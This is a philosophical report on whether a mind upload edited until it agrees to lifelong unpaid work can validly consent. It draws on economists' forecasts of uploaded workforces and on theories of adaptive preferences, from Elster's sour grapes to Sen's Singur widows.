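# Consent manufactured by editing an uploaded mind

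## Uploads, editing and what consent requires

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Writers call the copy an upload, a whole brain emulation or, for short, an em. Nobody has made one of a human being. The copy would consist of stored data, and whoever controlled the data could change what the copy wanted without persuading it of anything. This would complicate consent, the agreement by which a person permits others to do what would otherwise wrong her.

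The rest of this report uses one example. A company scans the brain of a woman called Mara and starts an upload from the scan. It offers the upload a contract to work for the company without pay for as long as it runs, and never leave. The upload refuses. The company then starts a second upload from the same scan. Its engineers repeatedly alter the values in the brain model, run the result and offer it the contract, until they have a copy that wants to sign. That copy reads the contract and signs gladly. The company keeps the unaltered scan of Mara on file.

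This report calls the human Mara the original and the record of her brain the stored scan. The upload that refused is the unedited copy, and the one that signed is the edited copy. Editing means changing an upload's brain model directly, without giving it reasons, so that its desires, values or beliefs change. Arguments, bribes and prolonged flattery are not editing, because they have to work through the listener's own judgement, and the listener may see through them.

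### What an upload would be

A convincing imitation of Mara would not count as an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a "simulation" if it gives the same outputs as its target by any means, and an "emulation" if it does so by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may catch the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. A chatbot trained on Mara's letters might likewise turn the contract down in her manner, but an emulation would turn it down because the model of her brain had gone through the process that would have led her to refuse.

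The philosopher David Chalmers describes several ways to upload a mind, and says the one widely expected to come first destroys the brain. Technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) uses the term "delayed uploading" for cases where the upload is activated some time after the scan, as Mara's copies were. The methods neuroscientists now use to map every synapse in a piece of tissue also start with a dead brain. If Mara's scan worked that way, she would be dead before either copy ran, and the closest anyone could come to asking her opinion would be to run the stored scan.

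The rest of the example depends on the copy being software. A living brain holds its memories and values in tissue that nobody can read out or duplicate. An upload would hold them as numbers in a file, which a computer can copy, save, return to an earlier version or partly overwrite, whatever the numbers stand for. The company could run a hundred Maras at once, which is one reason some economists have imagined whole workforces of uploads. It could save a copy on a good morning and restore it as often as it liked, and the copy would remember nothing that had happened since. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes a warning from Anders Sandberg, an early writer on the ethics of emulation, that an upload's mental states could be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". Others could also copy it without its knowledge.

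Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma whose makers treat her this way. Whenever she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. For office work, they find it best to make her believe she has just come back from a holiday. By the end she deeply holds the values they picked for her, and they feel authentic to her. Her makers also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on those values. Emma differs from Mara's copies in a way that matters a good deal for consent. Her makers build her from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers, and she starts with hardly any beliefs or desires to lose. The company that edits Mara's copy starts with a fully formed adult who has already said no.

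Nobody knows how to make such an edit. Bradley and Saad point out that even in today's language models, engineers find it hard to change behaviour in one narrow domain without changing it elsewhere. A human attitude to freedom is also unlikely to be stored in one place. The example assumes a clean edit. The copy keeps Mara's memories, her intelligence and her affection for her sister, and differs only in wanting to serve the company. This is the harder case, because a clumsy edit would leave a confused copy whose signature no one would take seriously.

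No human upload exists, and by late 2026 brain emulation had got only as far as the fruit fly, and only in part. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 simulated neurons from the wiring of one adult fly's brain and nerve cord and ran it, untrained, in a simulated body. It steered round obstacles to 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, compared with 18% for a network that had the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners. Of fifteen neural pathways whose role biologists already know, only seven fully passed the tests that the researchers had set in advance. Some of the shortfalls came from things that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as electrical synapses and the brain's background activity. When virtual flies spread across social media in September, Mineault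 (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". For the human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest volume mapped down to its synapses at about one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the whole, with 104 of some 16,000 neurons fully proofread. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran 86 billion simulated neurons, as many as a human brain has, but they generated the synapses from MRI data, which are too coarse to show them, so the result does not map any particular person's brain. The "digital twin" in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) will be an AI model trained on imaging from roughly 100 people.

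### The assumption that uploads are conscious

The following sections assume that uploads would be conscious persons, meaning that there is something it is like to be the edited copy and that it can understand, want and refuse things as an adult human can. (The pronoun "it" distinguishes a copy from the original and implies nothing about the copy's standing.) This assumption is disputed. Chalmers divides theorists into those who hold that only biological systems can be conscious and functionalists, who hold that the right causal organisation is enough in any material. He leans towards functionalism, and supports it by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her consciousness would either vanish with a single swap, fade while she went on behaving normally and noticed nothing, or stay. He finds the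 first two very hard to believe.

The argument covers only parts that duplicate their originals perfectly, and it leaves open how detailed the duplication must be. Chomanski reports the doubts of Eric Mandelbaum, who suggests that consciousness may depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form, in which case a model built neuron by neuron would lack it. Bradley and Saad's account does not require settling this dispute. They hold that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own, and an upload that talked and reasoned like Mara would surely qualify.

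If uploads are not conscious persons, the edited copy can neither consent nor be wronged, and the company has only adjusted a program until it produced a signature. The original, or her heirs, might still object to what the company does with a record of her brain, but their dispute would be about property and privacy.

### The conditions of valid consent

Medical ethics and contract law describe valid consent in similar terms. The person must be competent, meaning able to understand the choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. She must have the relevant information. She must choose voluntarily, free from force, threats, deceit and other controlling influence. In many dealings she must also be able to withdraw. A volunteer in a drug trial, for example, may leave at any time, though someone who sells a house cannot reclaim it a year later.

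The edited copy looks competent. Doctors who assess a patient's competence look at how she reasons, and a decision they think foolish does not by itself disqualify her. The copy can explain the contract clause by clause, compare the life it offers with the alternatives, and say why it prefers that life. An assessor could reasonably hesitate if the engineers had given the copy Emma's aversion to examining her own values, but the company does not need to add that aversion as a precaution.

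The edited copy's consent can also be informed. Bradley and Saad think Emma cannot give informed consent because her makers have to deceive her constantly about where she is and whether they are testing her. This does not apply to Mara, because the company can tell the edited copy that another upload from the same scan refused, how many rounds of editing came before this one, and exactly what the engineers changed. The copy may well reply that it is glad they made those changes.

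Voluntariness is the difficult condition, because the word has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, a choice is voluntary if nobody is pressuring the chooser when she makes it. No one threatens the edited copy, and it would sign even if no one else were there. The company does have enormous power over it. Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which one party is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An upload on a company's servers is vulnerable in this sense, since it depends on the company even for the electricity that keeps it running. But the unedited copy was equally dependent and still refused, so the edit, rather than dependence, explains why the edited copy agreed.

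In the wide sense, a choice is voluntary only if no one who wanted a particular answer controlled how the chooser arrived at it. The edited copy's consent clearly fails that standard, because the engineers kept altering the copy until it agreed and would have done the same if the terms had been twice as harsh. A signature is normally some evidence that the terms suit the signer, but this one is mainly evidence that the engineers were skilled enough to produce agreement. A defender of the company can answer that everyone's wishes have outside causes and that the copy is now acting on the wishes it has. Theorists of autonomy disagree about whether that answer is good enough.

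Consent to work ordinarily requires a power to withdraw, and the contract gives none, so on its face it fails. Courts in many countries will order an employee who breaks a contract to pay damages, but not to keep working. The company could add an exit clause at almost no cost, because a copy that wants to serve will not use it. If the copy begins to tire of the work, the company can erase its second thoughts by restoring the version saved on the day of signing. A right to leave would protect an upload only if it came with a ban on resetting and further editing. Bradley and Saad raise a related worry about Emma, whose mind changes so much during training that her agreement at one stage does not guarantee her agreement at another.

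They also argue that the standard of proof should rise with the stakes. Doctors demand stronger evidence of consent from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment for her own benefit. Unpaid service for life is more like the kidney donation, since it burdens the worker heavily and benefits someone else. A brief interview in which the edited copy sounds sensible and cheerful is therefore weak evidence of consent. It is less clear what would count as stronger evidence, since more interviews would only produce more answers from the same edited mind.

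### Three questions about one signature

Arguments about the edited copy often go wrong by answering one question and taking another as settled.

In the example, Mara did not agree to be edited. The original agreed to a scan, and the unedited copy was asked about a contract, but nobody raised editing with either of them. The edited copy cannot supply the missing consent, for a reason that Bradley and Saad give in Emma's case: consent to the process that engineers her consent would have to come before the process, and no such consent was available. Any approval the edited copy gives afterwards is a product of the editing. If Mara had signed a paper before the scan that allowed the company to alter her copies as it pleased, the dispute would be about whether she had the authority to sign for them, which depends partly on whether a copy is the same person as the original.

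Whether the edited copy's agreement is its own is a separate question, which Mara's permission does not settle. Everyone has values they never agreed to receive, from parents, school or their hometown, and people do not usually say that such values belong to somebody else. So the lack of permission does not show that the copy's wish to serve belongs to somebody else. A signed permission would not make the wish any more the copy's own either, because it would record only what Mara was willing to allow, and the wish would still have come from the engineers.

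Even if the unedited copy had accepted the contract, fully informed and under no pressure, many people would still say that no one may hold a person to lifelong unpaid work with no exit. Laws against slavery make no exception for volunteers. If these people are right, the company wrongs the edited copy by enforcing the contract, even if the copy's consent was valid.

That verdict would not settle the question about editing, though. The company could offer a salary, limit the term to ten years and let the copy resign at any time. The unedited copy might still say no, perhaps because it has other plans, and the company might still edit a second copy until it said yes. Most people would call that contract fair, but they would still have to decide whether the edited copy had consented to it.

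## Economists' forecasts of willing uploaded workers

The company had to edit Mara's copy because the unedited one rejected its terms. The economists who have written about uploaded workforces doubt that employers would often face such refusals. They expect that once workers can be copied, the market will fill with people who accept very hard terms, and they disagree about whether those people would be free.

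### Copying whoever will work for least

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines an upload who practises contract law and has no feelings either way about having copies of herself. She agrees to a copy whenever she thinks it would find its life worth living on what it could earn. The copy borrows the price of its hardware and repays the loan from its wages. She keeps making copies as long as contract lawyers earn more than the least she would live on, and each new lawyer pushes the wage down. The copying stops when pay reaches the lowest wage that any such upload will accept. By then many human lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her.

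In Hanson's forecast, the values of the population shift because some people copy themselves far more than others, not because anyone's mind is changed. He expects the most common values to be those of the few early uploads willing to work for the lowest pay. Attitudes to death would shift in the same way. Some people would regard deleting a short-lived copy as a kind of death, while others would think it no worse than forgetting a party where they drank too much. Hanson expects the second group to dominate because its members can accept risky or brief jobs that the first group turns down.

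Hanson also expects investors to speed up this process by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay a loan. Values might change even faster, he writes, if someone combined crude modification, the equivalent of mind-altering drugs or even torture, with the ability to restart the same upload from the same saved point as often as necessary. He does not recommend this. He suspects that ordinary human values vary enough for employers to manage without it, but he thinks that if it worked, someone would do it. His forecast has therefore included something close to Mara's edited copy from the beginning, as a refinement that most employers would not need.

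Hanson treats slavery partly as a crime and partly as a political mistake. A pirate who stole one copy of an upload might torture millions of duplicates into working in secret, so Hanson imagines uploads that prefer physical bodies, with skulls rigged to destroy their contents if anyone breaks in. He also warns against treating uploads as property, because segregated and exploited groups tend to rebel. That reason doesn't apply to a copy edited to have no wish to rebel.

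The forecast depends on uploads arriving before human-level artificial intelligence, and events since 1994 have mostly gone the other way. AI systems already do a good deal of paid programming, while researchers have emulated only part of a fly's nervous system. Cheap AI workers would remove most of the commercial reason to run uploaded ones. The question about Mara would still arise if one company edited one copy.

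Hanson expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). The first uploads in it come from high-earning volunteers, whose brains the scan destroys, and slavery is forbidden. Their copies mostly earn little more than their running costs and spend most of their time working, but they don't go hungry or get sick, and they can expect a comfortable retirement. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says competition would favor the most productive combination of people to scan, "mental tweaks", training methods and work habits, which makes small changes to a mind a way to raise output, as training is.

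A tweak could produce willingness without anyone intending it. Suppose the company adjusts Mara's copy in a thousand small ways to make it tire less easily, and keeps whichever version does the most work. That version might be one that no longer minds having no life outside the job. It would be odd if the engineers' lack of intent alone made its consent sounder.

### Workers who will not complain

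The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book, and the two men debated it by email. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hughes points out that employers already prefer people who work long hours, stay loyal and never organise, and he expects them to use any drug or implant that makes people this way. He wants states to outlaw "loyalty drugs/chips", as they once outlawed serfdom and company towns, and to guarantee uploads a share of their own processing time for purposes other than work.

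Hanson replies with an example about enforcement. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an upload, and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. John Smith, an upload, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, he pays $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies presumably will not complain, because they are John Smith and the business was their idea. To catch him, inspectors would have to examine every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes agrees that a wage floor would need global governance.

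Much of labour law relies on somebody complaining, and the example shows how that fails when the workers want the arrangement. Edited copies would be worse placed than Smith's copies, which at least share a plan that he made for his own benefit. The edited copy of Mara would defend a plan that benefits only the company. Hughes's proposed ban on loyalty chips has an advantage here over a minimum wage because it forbids the act of installing them, so an inspector could prove a breach from the engineers' records without finding a worker who felt wronged.

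Hanson insists throughout that he is forecasting, not recommending, but he does think it is good to create people whose lives are worth living, even if they are very poor. On that view, a high minimum wage has a drawback that Hughes does not count, because it would keep most uploads from ever existing.

### Testing copies for loyalty

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives the most detailed account of how an owner might produce workers with reliable motives. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. He defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads who will each accept deletion to serve the group's aims. The procedure is roughly as follows.

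1. The owner saves the upload's state at regular intervals and finds the moment at which it works best, rested and undistracted. For each short task the owner starts a copy from that moment and deletes it when the task is done.
2. The owner gives thousands or millions of copies different kinds of training, tests them, uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the others.
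3. The owner alters the software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic change. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. The owner deletes the failures and keeps the rare improvement.
4. The owner puts copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects the running software directly, to establish where their loyalties lie.
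5. The owner copies the trusted version as many times as the work requires. Each copy runs for a limited period and then gives way to a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience can change its values.

Shulman introduces the alterations as a way to raise productivity, then remarks that the same methods could produce "emulations with trusted motivations". For that purpose, he describes only the testing and the resetting in detail. He also thinks some people alive today already hold the views that a superorganism needs, such as a belief that a copy's survival is as good as one's own, or the devotion of a soldier who would die for her country, so he is not relying on edits alone.

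The tests would give an owner very good evidence that a copy's loyalty was sincere, probably better than any employer has had about a human, but no evidence that the loyalty was the copy's own in any deeper sense. Because the owner deletes every copy that fails, a perfect record, like the edited copy's signature, mainly reflects the owner's persistence. If the company put Mara's edited copy through staged temptations to quit and it stayed each time, a court could be confident that the copy meant what it signed, but the tests would not help resolve the dispute.

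Shulman observes that an upload, rather than a company, might do the editing. Suppose an upload, A, makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. A's wishes are best met if B and C also care about each other, so she has a reason to use these techniques on her own descendants, even if she began by caring only about her own future. B's altered values would then come from someone who cared about B and who was B until the moment of copying. That seems better than editing by a company that wants free labour. But B still had no say, and an upload who edits her copies to love working for her is in much the same position as the company.

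Shulman expects this to happen because of competition. Once wages fall to the cost of running an upload, a lineage with a modest advantage can outbid the rest for computing power, and uploads who look after their own interests can no longer afford to exist. A country that bans the practice might fall behind one that allows it. Shulman warns that the same pressure could force people to adopt alterations that risk insanity or changed values, and he suggests shaping the first uploads in benevolent directions "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation".

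In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts the economics. He argues that an owner who keeps returning to one saved copy loses what copies learn on different jobs, because there may be no easy way to merge their experience into one mind. He also notes that genes and culture have had a very long time to make people loyal to their teams. If people could be more devoted without losing anything else, he reasons, they probably would be already, so engineers who increase devotion should expect to reduce something else, such as mental agility. This argument has some force against crude edits but is weaker against careful ones. Evolution shaped people to spread their own genes, so its failure to make them devoted to an employer does not show that devotion has to make them less intelligent.

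Hanson thinks employers could instead rely mostly on ordinary contracts, since a mind can agree to the terms of a copy's life, including when it will end, before the copy is made. Agreeing in advance to deletion raises its own consent problem, as does agreeing to work as a condition of being run at all, because in both cases the person is bargaining over her existence as well as a job.

### Slaves or indebted workers

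Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan reviewed *The Age of Em* on Econlib in June 2016 and thought the book's uploads were far too much like ordinary people. He asked why employers who could copy anyone would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He also rejected Hanson's claim that pain is a poor motivator in advanced jobs. He said employers do not use it now because free workers would quit, and gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and worked hard for fear of execution.

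In July Caplan argued that most people will not regard uploads as human, so the law will not protect them. Humans will decide whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, and slavery will be one of the options. Morals and law aside, he argued, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner does not know what the worker can do. Copying removes that obstacle, because an owner can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, record what they achieve, and demand the same from the rest on pain of torture. Owners will also have chosen the copies for docility, so there is little danger of rebellion.

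In this account, docile workers save their owners the expense of frightening them. In a later post on Econlib, Caplan recalls that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them obedient, and says emulation would achieve the same result sooner. He regards this outcome as excellent for humanity because he does not believe uploads would be conscious. His prediction does not depend on that belief, only on owners feeling no sympathy for uploads, and he expects people to treat uploads about as they treat video game characters.

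Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery*, after reading about the economics of slavery. Owning a person, he says, means controlling her pain, her actions and her income. Owners have combined these kinds of control in different ways. Under full control, the owner dictates each action and threatens pain, which suited galley rowing, silver mining and cotton picking. Domestic and skilled slaves often had more discretion and kept some of what they earned, because flogging can't make a person attentive or ingenious. Other owners let a slave live and work as she chose in return for regular payments, as a lender would, or sold her freedom back to her and her associates. Hanson expects uploads to do mostly complex jobs, where motivation matters and sabotage is costly, and he thinks debt would give an investor nearly everything that ownership could.

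He found little sign that employers or owners have prized docility. Buyers in the American South paid more for craft skills and for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, but he found no data about docility itself. Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which is associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. The most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He adds in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans will destroy the brain, so either the people scanned will expect their copies to be treated decently or somebody will kill them against their will.

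Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's July post, added an argument about supervision. If uploads run much faster than people, an owner who checks on them once a day sees them about once every three or four of their years. The owner could learn a great deal from Caplan's tests about short, repeated tasks, but much less about a manager's judgement over a subjective decade. The owner could appoint loyal uploads as overseers, but would then have to trust them.

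Hanson's argument about efficiency looks stronger for complicated work done by people who resent their position. He concedes that some jobs would probably suit full control and that attitudes to slavery might change. If the law allowed slavery and one productive upload became a slave, copies of it could fill an entire slave sector, even though few people would ever submit.

Hanson's case depends on slaves' resentment, though, and editing could remove it. Slaves shirk, sabotage and run away because they want to be elsewhere. The edited copy of Mara wants to be where it is, so its owner would get, without paying wages, the motivated worker that Hanson thinks only freedom or debt can supply. The threats Caplan describes would also be unnecessary. Neither economist has evidence on whether engineers could remove the resentment and leave the ingenuity.

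Hanson writes that the milder packages do not seem strongly objectionable "when they result from free choices". An edited copy would say that it chose freely, but the economics of slavery gives no way to judge whether it did.

### Four ways to get a willing worker

These forecasts tend to treat willingness as one thing, but an owner could get it in four ways. She could scan someone who is already willing, find a moment when an unwilling person would have agreed, press an unedited copy until it gives in, or edit a copy to make it willing.

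Copying someone who is already willing offers the best consent available. Matt Cederholm, another reader of Caplan's post, asked why owners would not simply copy people who enjoy servitude, since such people surely exist. Suppose such a man reads the contract, understands that copies of him will live under it, and volunteers. The copy wakes with a wish to serve that developed over the man's lifetime, and it can confirm the agreement for itself. The company selected him for this wish but did not edit it. His signature is also some evidence that the terms are tolerable, because he would presumably refuse if they were bad enough, and harsher terms would attract fewer volunteers.

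Mark Bahner replied to Cederholm that nobody could enjoy slavery, because the US Constitution defines it as involuntary servitude. The Thirteenth Amendment names the two separately and forbids both, so enjoying servitude would not make the volunteer's contract lawful. A more serious doubt is that some people want little because they have never been offered much, and an owner who searches the world for cheerful servants will probably find many of them among the poor.

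The second method is to search one person's mental states for a moment when they would consent. Shulman proposes saving states to find a person's most productive hour, and an owner could search for the most compliant hour in the same way. The unedited copy of Mara refuses on most days, but it might say yes one evening after a quarrel with her sister and some kind words from a manager. The company could save the copy's state that evening and start every later copy from it. Every value in that saved copy is Mara's, and nobody has lied to it or threatened it.

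Such a yes might be good enough for an hour's work, but it is poor consent to a lifetime of service. A person who agrees to something in a low mood can normally reconsider the next morning, but this copy is reset before then. Each copy agrees to its own short stretch of work, and only the owner sees that the stretches add up to decades of labour by someone who would usually have said no. If the company could also arrange what happened on the evening before it saved the copy, choosing the moment would start to overlap with the third method, persuasion and pressure.

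Honest persuasion can produce valid consent. If the company explains something about the work that Mara had misunderstood, and the unedited copy changes its mind, nobody has wronged it. But the company can also restart the copy. A human salesman gets a few attempts, and the customer remembers the earlier ones. The company could try ten thousand speeches on ten thousand fresh copies and use the one that worked, and the last copy would think it was hearing the first speech. One remedy would be to tell the copy how many times it had already refused and what the company had said each time. If a speech still succeeded after that disclosure, the company could fairly claim to have persuaded the copy.

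Threats and deception are simpler cases, because they break conditions of consent that everyone accepts. Caplan's owners rely on threats. The short story *Lena* (2021), by the science fiction writer qntm, shows how far deception alone might go. Written as an encyclopedia article, it describes the first working scan of a human brain, taken in 2031 from a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo. The scan is a worse worker than later ones in some respects, but it starts out compliant because Acevedo was proud of the project and pleased that it had succeeded. Users keep it compliant by telling it that the year is 2033, so it believes it is a pioneer. On menial work its effort drops after a few hundred hours and it then revolts, but users can always start a fresh copy. Nobody needs to edit Acevedo's values. His copies agree to help with a research project that ended long ago, so they have not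 consented to the work they are doing.

The living Acevedo comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted, but courts have ruled that he has no legal right to restrict its use. His objection is separate from the deception of his copies, who would still be working under a false belief even if he had approved of everything. If the users had told a copy the truth and it had chosen to carry on, his disapproval would not obviously have cancelled its choice, though it would still be unclear how far an original may speak for a scan of himself. qntm has since said that the story is not really about uploading, according to MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), where a reader took it as a comment on present-day reality.

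Editing, which includes the simulated drugs and surgery on Shulman's list, can produce consent without lies, threats or a well-chosen moment. The other methods depend on something in the person that the owner did not put there, such as a taste for service, a passing mood, a susceptibility to some argument or a fear of pain. If the terms became harsh enough, a company that relied on choosing the right person or moment, or on honest argument, would run out of people who would accept them, whereas Mara's engineers could have kept editing.

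The volunteer is a better comparison for the edited copy than a frightened slave is, because both the volunteer and the copy understand the contract and want to sign it. A psychologist who interviewed them might find no difference in their attitudes to the work. Anyone who accepts the volunteer's consent but rejects the edited copy's has to base the distinction on how each came to want the job.

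## The fox, the grapes and the widows who did not complain

A volunteer who has always liked serving is easier to accept than Mara's edited copy, but some people like serving mainly because nobody has ever offered them anything else. Economists and philosophers have written about such people since the early 1980s. They call a preference adaptive if a person has it because her options were poor and would probably not have it if they were better. If the edited copy's wish to serve were adaptive, we would already have a reason to give its signature little weight. The concept grew out of two examples, a fox in a fable and a group of Indian widows. Neither matches Mara's case exactly, because the company changed the copy and left its options as they were.

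### The fox

In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story to criticize utilitarianism, which judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1982) points out that a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since he does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because he expected never to get them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping him away. Elster makes the argument again in his 1983 book of the same name.

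He calls what happened to the fox adaptive preference formation. Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and something like a drive relieves the tension by making whatever is out of reach seem less attractive. People neither choose this process nor notice it. It often goes too far, so that they end up wanting less than they could get.

Several other processes look similar from the outside. Suppose a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city, moves anyway and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, he will still prefer it after he returns home, but if he has only adapted, he will go back to preferring the country. Elster thinks social policy should give extra weight to wants that come from learning, whereas adapted wants depend only on where the labourer lives.

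In character planning, a person notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change his desires, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. He usually does this by learning to appreciate what he has, whereas the fox belittles what he can't have. A man in a less than perfect marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he might focus on his wife's good points. Either habit could leave him content, but only the second is one he could have deliberately adopted. Elster thinks it can improve his life without reducing his autonomy, meaning his capacity to live by wants that are really his own.

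The contrast with manipulation matters most for Mara. In manipulation, somebody else shapes a person's wants, usually to his own advantage. Elster doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he argues that a ruler's conduct may lead his subjects to admire him, but only as long as he is not trying to win their admiration. The subjects learn to be content because they could not bear constant frustration, and the ruler merely benefits.

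He admits that he cannot define an autonomous want and can only list ways in which wants go wrong. He offers two checks for whether necessity shaped a want, as it did the fox's. One is freedom to do otherwise. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it and knows all this, then necessity did not shape her want. He adds that "all other kinds of disreputable psychic mechanisms" may still have shaped it.

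Elster's other check, which he proposes tentatively, is for reversed preferences. Let P₁ and P₂ be a person's strict preferences under two different sets of available options. Her preferences fail the check if she ranks some x above some y under P₁ but y above x under P₂. Losing an option may reasonably make her indifferent between things she once ranked, but it gives her no reason to reverse the ranking. In Elster's example, a free civilian would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is inside and cannot leave, he might come to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last.

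### The copy that did not need to adapt

The edited copy's wish to serve is not adaptive by this definition. Both copies had the same offer, so a difference in options cannot explain why only one signed. The contract severely restricts the edited copy's options, but the copy wanted to serve before it signed, so the wish led to the restriction. Elster calls that pattern precommitment and compares it to marrying in order to make it harder to leave.

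The engineers engaged in manipulation, which he says can be "condemned out of hand" on grounds of autonomy. He gives little argument for this, perhaps because he did not think anyone could manipulate people very well. An owner who can edit a brain model can deliberately produce the devotion that Veyne's rulers could get only as a by-product. The case against the company therefore depends on the condemnation much more than his essay does, and a defender of the company is entitled to ask for the reasons behind it.

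Neither of his checks would catch the edited copy. If the company adds an exit clause, the copy passes the freedom check, because it is free to sign or refuse and knows it. It also passes the reversal check. The unedited copy prefers a life outside the company to one of unpaid service, and the edited copy prefers the opposite, but the check only compares one person's rankings under different sets of options. A well-made edited copy would prefer unpaid service whatever options the company gave it. Its preference would be steadier than most people's, because the engineers could keep editing the copy to make it so.

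An unedited copy could have adaptive preferences in the full sense. If the company left one in a simulated office for twenty subjective years, with no visitors and no other offers, it might gradually conclude that life outside was overrated and that the contract was fairly generous. That would be sour grapes, and it might wear off if the company let the copy leave. In a mixed case, the engineers might strengthen only the copy's general tendency to make the best of things and then leave it in the office. The copy would become content through a process that ordinary people go through all the time, though it would adapt much faster and further than Mara would have.

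### Causes that work only while hidden

Character planning and adaptation can both leave a person wanting only what she can get. The philosopher Ben Colburn argued in 2011 that adaptation is worse because it depends on concealment. If the fox understood that he scorned the grapes only because he could not reach them, he would see that this was no reason to think badly of them, and he could hardly go on scorning them. Colburn calls an influence covert if it can explain a person's preference only while she is unaware that it does. Covert influence undermines her autonomy because she has not decided on the preference for herself. The Stoic who trains himself to want less knows what he is doing, so his self-training can support his autonomy.

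The company's edit is not covert in this sense, because the copy could learn everything about it and still want to sign. This is awkward for Colburn, because an influence that survives discovery looks more worrying than one that discovery would undo. He could fairly reply that covert influence is only one way of failing to decide for oneself, and that having engineers install the decision is another. But then the fault in the copy's consent has nothing to do with hidden causes, and he would need a separate account of which openly acknowledged causes stop a person from deciding for herself.

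Other philosophers think critics have been too hard on the fox. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Someone too short for professional basketball may take up chess, come to love it, know why she started and be glad she did. It would be silly to tell her to distrust her love of chess. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them, and the chess player approves of hers.

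The edited copy does very well by this standard. If the engineers had given it only a strong urge to serve, and left Mara's opinion of such urges alone, the copy might have regarded its desire as an addict regards a craving, and it would probably not have signed gladly. The company kept editing until it had a copy that signed gladly, so that copy also approves of its wish to serve. Bruckner's test is sensible for the chess player because her height changed what she wanted but not her judgement. The company had every reason to change the copy's judgement too, so the copy's approval adds little to what its signature already showed.

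### The widows of Singur

The other founding example comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in 1944 at Singur in Bengal. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) describes it as the country's first public health survey. Bengal had suffered a terrible famine the year before, and the people questioned included many widows and widowers. The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to their answers in the 1980s. By his account, 48.5% of the widowers described themselves as ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows in rural Bengal were among the poorest and worst-fed people in a poor society, so they were very unlikely to be so much healthier than the widowers.

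Sen reported that 45.6% of the widowers, and none of the widows, said their health was indifferent. That leaves about 3% of the widowers and 2.5% of the widows who said they were ill. Nearly all the difference between the groups was therefore in the vaguer complaint, which depends on how well a person expects to feel. This fits Sen's interpretation that the widows expected very little. But the widows may instead have thought it was not their place to complain to an official, or somebody else may have answered for them. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that in Indian health surveys one member of a household may answer for another.

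Sen's later *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) gives a more general account of how this happens. Sen discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, may find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's welfare. He rejects the conclusion some anthropologists drew, that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in such societies. He thinks that when a family gives its women less food and medical care, a woman's habit of thinking only about the family keeps the arrangement going. Deprived people may not know that society could change, or may be resigned to fate, and learning to take pleasure in small mercies protects them from disappointment.

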